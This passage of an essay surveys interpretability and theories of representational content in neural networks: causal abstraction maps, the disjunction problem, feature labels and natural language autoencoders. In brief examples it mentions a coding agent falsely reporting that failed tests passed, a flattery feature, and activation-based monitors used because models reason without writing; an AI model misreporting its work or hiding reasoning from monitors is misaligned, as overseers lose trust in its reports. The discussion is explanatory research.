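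Another possibility is to allow any map but penalize complexity, because the simpler the map that works, the more of the algorithm must be in the network. The Pythia results suggest that the complexity of the map needed does reflect what the network has learned. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, whereas maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training.

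A lookup table of the kind in the proof would be very large. With n inputs it needs n(n − 1) entries for one variable, or about 163 million for the 12,769 pairs in addition modulo 113. Maps that compute part of the algorithm by a compact rule are harder to judge. In the one-step circuit, for example, the map needs only one extra comparison. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. Control tasks and measures of description length can rank maps, but they don't determine how complex a map can be before it should be rejected.

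### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept the theorem. They see a benefit in it, because it provides a way to control any successful network one variable at a time, in terms that people understand. They compare it to the good regulator results, which also derive an internal model from successful behaviour. But they think that predicting what a system will do with untried inputs requires a mapping that uses vehicles "native to how the system works", and that we should judge the mapping by its predictions.

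One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. They got perfect scores on random language models when the test sentences were new but the names in them were familiar. When they used different names in training and testing, they could no longer align the random model. They could still align the trained model perfectly using a non-linear map, and fairly well using a linear one.

Test inputs have to be new in a way that the map hasn't already learned to handle, not just new examples. In the pair-matching experiments, every test input was made of new random numbers, and the maps still reached over 80% on random networks. How to choose the inputs depends on the task.

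Huang and colleagues (2025), whom Geiger and colleagues cite in defence of looking for algorithms, tested predictions about changes of this sort. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two limits might be asked about Turkish lira instead. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, and their approach helped where other ways of predicting could fail. Roughly, models succeeded when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used. Predicting what a model does on its own is a harder test than interchange accuracy, because the map can't produce the right answer by rewriting the activations.

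We already know the one-step circuit's verdict on all sixteen inputs, so there are no new ones to try. We can still distinguish it from the two-step circuit by damaging each of them. If D₁ gets stuck at 0 in the one-step circuit, every verdict stays correct, but if B₁ gets stuck at 0 in a real two-step circuit, eight of the sixteen verdicts are wrong. Anyone who claims that the one-step circuit has two steps should have predicted those errors for it too. So it seems right to demand predictions, provided that they cover faults and further training as well as unfamiliar inputs.

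Geiger and colleagues also consider whether an independent theory of content could narrow down the mappings. Harding's conditions can't do this if the re-described circuit meets them. We could add a condition that later processing must read the vehicle, which would disqualify D₁. But on many theories, a state gets its content from its causal role, which depends partly on which algorithm we map onto the network. To avoid circularity, the theory would have to draw on something else, such as how the state came to be there or what the system needs it for.

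### Explanations that remain tied

Even with a sensible limit on maps, several explanations may still fit a network. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that several algorithms can align with one network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of the same network.

Ordinary accuracy won't break such ties. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined 50 small networks on a task that depends on whether a handwritten digit is large (5 or more). In some of the training data, the ink always matched the digit's size, so a network could use either one, and its accuracy on more images of the same kind couldn't show which it used. The paper's method keeps every explanation that fits the evidence so far and stops testing when they all predict the same output for every intervention up to a chosen size.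 That would be enough for many purposes, since the remaining explanations could differ only on interventions we don't plan to make.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way without first specifying how either one works. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test for equivalence, they make copies of each network, altering parts that don't matter for the task, and check whether copies of the same network have more similar activations than copies of different networks. A score of 1 means that this comparison doesn't distinguish the two sets of copies.

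They tried it on six hand-written transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 variants of each. Four of the designs sort the numbers and two count them. The sorting designs scored 0.43 on average with one another but only 0.01 with the counting designs. For indirect object identification, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 across the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families. However, the method depends on limiting which maps are allowed, because it measures how well a linear function turns one set of activations into the other. If we allowed any map, every network covered by Sutter and colleagues' theorem would fit every algorithm for its task, and by this definition all those algorithms would be equivalent.

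Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from an abstraction that already gives each variable its own block of coordinates. They prove that we can safely re-describe the values within a block in any reversible way, and move coordinates around if we keep track of which variable each belongs to. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction that could be built on them. This fairly describes the problem with the one-step circuit, where B₂ depends on both D₁ and D₂. But many harmless rotations also mix coordinates, so we can't use the theorem to choose the initial blocks.

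Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend stating exactly which interventions support a claim and which rival explanations they leave open. Suppose changing some activations makes a language model refuse harmful requests more often. This supports a claim about the effect on the prompts tested, but doesn't show that those activations are the model's only refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new way of tricking the model. They compare such rival explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In the same way, the pair (2,0) distinguished between two explanations of the small network's difference detector, sameness and counting 1s.

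## Saying which content a state has

The pair (2,0) helped to show what the small network's detector responds to, but not which of those responses are correct. A state's content is supposed to determine that. If a state responds to dogs and occasionally to a fox, we can say that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents dog-like shapes and has never been wrong. In a language model, it might instead represent the word "dog" and the words that usually appear near it. The state could pass every causal test described so far under all three descriptions.

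A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic language model, is a real example. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units on the model's activations. As Chalmers recounts, one unit responds to text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding direction, Claude's answers kept coming back to the bridge. The feature therefore carries information about the bridge and affects what the model does, but other bridges can activate it too.

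| Proposed content | When the feature would be wrong |
|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | It responds to a different bridge |
| The Golden Gate Bridge or a bridge like it | It responds to something that isn't such a bridge |
| The words "Golden Gate Bridge" and others that often go with them | It responds where those words are unlikely to appear |

Amplifying the feature doesn't show whether it represents the bridge or the words that go with "Golden Gate Bridge", because an answer about the bridge also consists of those words. Some features may not represent anything in the outside world. Chalmers mentions a unit that is active when the model flatters its user. It may represent flattery, or it may only be part of what makes the model flatter people, since someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

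### Causes and correlations

On causal and informational theories, a state represents whatever normally causes it, or whatever it varies with under the right conditions. To apply these theories, a researcher runs the model on many inputs and looks for the property that best predicts when the state is active.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that this isn't enough, and Landau and Keren apply his argument to machine learning. If a horse in poor light activates the same state as a dog, the state varies more closely with "dog, or horse in poor light" than with "dog". This is called the disjunction problem. Suppose the bridge feature is active on 1,000 passages, of which 950 are about the Golden Gate Bridge and 50 are about other bridges. "The Golden Gate Bridge" fits 95% of these passages, but "the Golden Gate Bridge or one of the other bridges that activate this feature" fits all of them. A search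 for the best correlation therefore favours the description under which the feature can never be wrong, just as the ratio rule fitted the small network better than the sameness rule did.

Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct responses, not the other way round. If the feature responds to other bridges only because it responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, its responses to other bridges are errors. A researcher could test this by training the model until the feature stopped responding to the Golden Gate Bridge and checking whether it still responded to other bridges. They could then train away its response to other bridges and check whether it still responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The result might well be unclear, because both responses probably depend on many of the same weights.

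The causal chain also has several links. When someone sees a dog, the chain includes the reflected light and the image on the retina as well as the dog. For a model that has only received text, it runs from the bridge to a writer, then to the writer's words, and then to the activations. The words are closer to the activations than the bridge is. They are also more reliable causes, since people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He also discusses a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to send convincing replies. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that its messages about coconuts mean nothing to it.

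Researchers can learn only so much about a state's content from the network alone. If the inhabitants of a distant planet had produced exactly the same texts and pictures as ours, but about a different bridge, a model trained there in the same way would have the same weights and activations. Yet on most current theories, its feature would be about their bridge. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the network's surroundings or settling for content that depends only on what is inside the network. For water, that internal content might be "the clear liquid around here".

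### What training selected for

Other philosophers answer the disjunction problem by appealing to function and history. Ruth Millikan holds that a state's content is the condition that had to hold for the processes that use the state to succeed in the past. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that flies by, but this has kept frogs alive only because those things were usually food. On Millikan's view, the frog's state therefore represents food, and it is inaccurate when a pellet causes it. Karen Neander also appeals to history, but she holds that the frog's visual system has the function of responding to small, dark, moving things, so the state is accurate when a pellet causes it.

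A network most obviously gets its functions from training. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea allows that learning from feedback can give a system functions, as natural selection can. Williams applies this to language models. Pretraining, the first stage of their training, adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable, whether or not the text is true. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people rate their answers and training favours the kind those people prefer.

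Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write that it is Warsaw. A model that has only been pretrained succeeds at its task if it still answers "Warsaw". Williams argues that a model trained on human ratings would be wrong to give that answer, because raters prefer true answers, so training favoured its answers partly for being true. This seems only partly right, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and those who hadn't heard about the move would also have rewarded "Warsaw".

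The function of the whole model doesn't by itself determine the content of one feature. A researcher could switch off the bridge feature on training passages about other bridges and measure whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do, the feature's responses to other bridges probably helped the model during training and would be hard to call mistakes. If the predictions get worse only for passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, the other responses look like errors that training never removed. This test could decide between the first two rows of the table, but not between the bridge and the words, since responding to either would have improved the same predictions.

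Theories based on history also imply that two identical networks can differ in content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact copy of a person. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts that this "Swampman" has no settled content at first, but acquires it by learning from its surroundings. The same would apply to a random set of weights that happened to match Claude's. Every experiment on the two networks would give the same results, so on this theory a researcher also needs the training record to say what content each has.

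### Structures that the model exploits

Williams examines a theory that might distinguish a state that represents a bridge from one that represents words about the bridge. On this theory, a group of states represents a group of things if the relations among the states match the relations among the things and the system uses that match. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark found that they could read the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations.

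Such correspondences are easy to find, so finding one proves little. Representation learning, in which networks develop their own internal encodings, has been successful, but Kieval (2026) warns against inferring from this that a network represents something. Landau and Keren criticise a similar inference in Huh and colleagues' 2024 "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which suggests that models are converging on the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair of inputs, compared these similarities across models, and found that larger and better models agreed more.

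Agreement between two models doesn't determine what either one represents, since both could be picking up the same patterns in text. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that chance similarities become more common as models grow, and much of the agreement disappeared when they corrected for this.

Williams therefore sets two further conditions. One, which Mallory also sets, is that later processing must use the relations among the states. In language models, Merullo and colleagues found that adding one particular vector to an activation often moved the model's answer from a country towards its capital, for example from "China" to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the result is some evidence that the model uses such relations.

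The system must also succeed because its states match that structure rather than another. Williams proposes altering the activations to match either the facts or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. Researchers would need cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but texts may mention Australia more often with Sydney. For the bridge, researchers could compare nearby places, such as Alcatraz, with the famous bridges that writers tend to mention alongside it.

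Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of such a test. When they pushed activations away from the values that matched a city's true position, the models got worse at naming the city's country. Pushing activations closer to those values helped only slightly. But they didn't try the rival structure based on text. They also scored the models' answers by whether they were true. Because the models had only been trained to predict words, Williams's standard would require scoring the answers by how probable they were.

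### What follows from a state

A state's role in inference might also fix its content. If the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, activating it in a prompt about an unnamed landmark should lead the model to infer that the landmark is in California and that people can drive across it. A state that represents bridges in general would support only the second inference. Researchers using this theory have to test many consequences, not just whether the model names the bridge.

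Some evidence suggests that language models' states are tied to particular words. Chalmers notes that after researchers edited a model to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Models also handled "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately, whereas someone with a single concept of cheese would draw the same conclusions from either word. But these results come from edits to facts, and the bridge feature responds to pictures as well as text, which makes it harder to explain as a state for words alone.

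Chalmers thinks correlations work well for the contents of perception but less well for abstract concepts like addition. Inference and other kinds of use work better for abstract concepts, but they often leave several contents possible. Many philosophers therefore combine correlations with use.

Another tradition assigns content by interpreting the whole system. In 1974, David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, wants and means. On his view, the right interpretation is roughly the one that makes the most sense of Karl as a rational person. Chalmers would apply this approach to a network by starting with its weights, activations and history. An interpreter would assign the bridge feature whatever content fits best with everything else the model seems to believe and want.

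*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) objects that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires could fit an agent equally well, even if we assume that it is ideally rational. For example, if a coding agent reports that its tests passed when they failed, it may believe that they passed and want to be honest, or it may know that they failed and want approval. If both interpretations fit equally well, the thought log that Chalmers wants would depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

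In this example, a researcher could try to tell the two interpretations apart by looking for a state that registers the failed test and checking whether it affects the report. The interpretations also predict different behaviour when honesty would earn more approval. The objection is more serious for interpretations that predict the same result for every check of this kind. We could then still use the log to predict what the agent will do, but we couldn't treat each entry as a fact about the agent.

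### Labels written by language models

People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. The labelling model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. To score the description, a model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* describes a harder test, in which researchers put the predicted activations back into the original network and check whether it behaves as before. This test can fail even when the labels are accurate, because the autoencoder can't rebuild the activations perfectly.

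Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can often study a network's own neurons directly. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and cases like this convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an improved network easy to interpret. testingthewaters (2026) reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire, the company behind this work, also produced automated explanations that predict how neurons behave.

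Successful predictions are good evidence that a label describes when a feature is active. But this score measures correlation, so the disjunction problem also applies to it. If the feature is also active for some other bridges, "the Golden Gate Bridge and some other bridges" would score higher than "the Golden Gate Bridge", even if those extra activations were mistakes. The labelling model also works from the passages, not from the network's internal state. When Claude labelled Claude's features, it relied on its own judgement about whether a passage concerned a bridge, which Chalmers calls "somewhat questionable".

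### Turning an activation into text

The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, works on the activation itself, using one linear map per layer to turn it into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to the lens, including a filter for spurious words. Even with a perfect list, we couldn't tell whether a state is about a bridge or the word "bridge".

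Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers train them on cases where they already know the answer from the text that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted a method that doesn't need known answers. They use two copies of the model they are studying:

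1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild better.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the company scores descriptions this way because it can't check them directly, since nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes. The score is

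1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the real activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the mean. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of the source text. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

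They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. In one run, the second line then ended with "a ferocious mouse". The word before the rhyme had changed too, which is some evidence that the model was planning towards the rhyme. But this kind of steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

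### The state or the describer

A description could be accurate because the verbalizer inferred the text's topic and added likely details it learned in training. This clearly happens to some extent, since the description of a text that mentions a dynasty may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes these figures and tests how much the descriptions depend on the summaries used at the start.

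In that experiment, Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions for one autoencoder and ordinary ones for another. Both autoencoders described activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and Claude then judged their claims against the text.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding score before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Rebuilding score afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
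| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, possibly because even its false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word scored 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to decode, so the two copies could share a code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. As with an unrestricted alignment map, a high score could then come from the learned translation rather than from accurate descriptions.

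Training removed some material unrelated to the activations. When Claude ended every starting description with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps. But a high rebuilding score shows only that a description carries information about the activation, not that its claims are true. The figures for Opus 4.6 suggest that larger models may do better. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public version of the tool, warns users about false descriptions and asks for tests that are hard to game.

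The judges in this experiment compared the claims with the text, so even a high rate of plausible claims wouldn't show that the descriptions reflect the state. A better test would use an activation whose content differs from the text. For example, a researcher could insert the bridge direction while the model processes a recipe. If the description then mentions the bridge, the mention must have come from the activation, because nothing in the recipe suggests it. This would show that the verbalizer's descriptions depend on the state, but not whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right name for what the state represents.

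Descriptions of a model's internal states can be useful before anyone settles what content those states have. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The examples confirmed the general theme of the descriptions independently of the autoencoder.

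Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor them by reading what they write. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Using them in monitors seems right, since investigators can check the suspicious cases they flag by other means.

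### Whether weights could have content too

Informational theories can't give weights content about the current input, because weights don't vary with it. Theories that assign content by function look more promising, since training keeps weights for their effects, but Millikan's version also requires that something use the state as a stand-in for something else. Later layers use activations in this way. The weights' function is to produce those activations, and having that function doesn't make them representations, just as the heart's function of pumping blood doesn't make it one.

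If a state's role in inference fixes its content, the weights help determine what the activations mean, because they determine which activation leads to which. This doesn't give the weights any content of their own. Interpreting the whole system could support the claim that a model believes that Paris is in France even when the belief isn't active, but the belief would belong to the model and not to any particular weights.

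Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, give weights a different kind of meaning. In their system, activations refer to objects, and each position in an activation stands for a property. The interpretation of the weights specifies how the input's properties are kept, replaced or combined to give the output's properties, but the weights themselves don't refer to anything. In the small network, the weights leading into h₁ would turn "the first value" and "the second value" into "how far the first exceeds the second". This describes clearly what weights do, but Giunti and Garavaglia deliberately leave open what makes any such interpretation the right one.

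Structural correspondence is the most promising way to give weights content of their own. The fan-ins in O'Brien and Opie's colour network resembled average colour spectra, which meets Williams's first requirement. Researchers could test the second by moving the weights closer to either the true average spectra or a rival pattern, and comparing how much each change helps the network sort colours it wasn't trained on. If moving them towards the true averages helped more, we would have good reason to say that the weights represent what red, green and blue surfaces are like.
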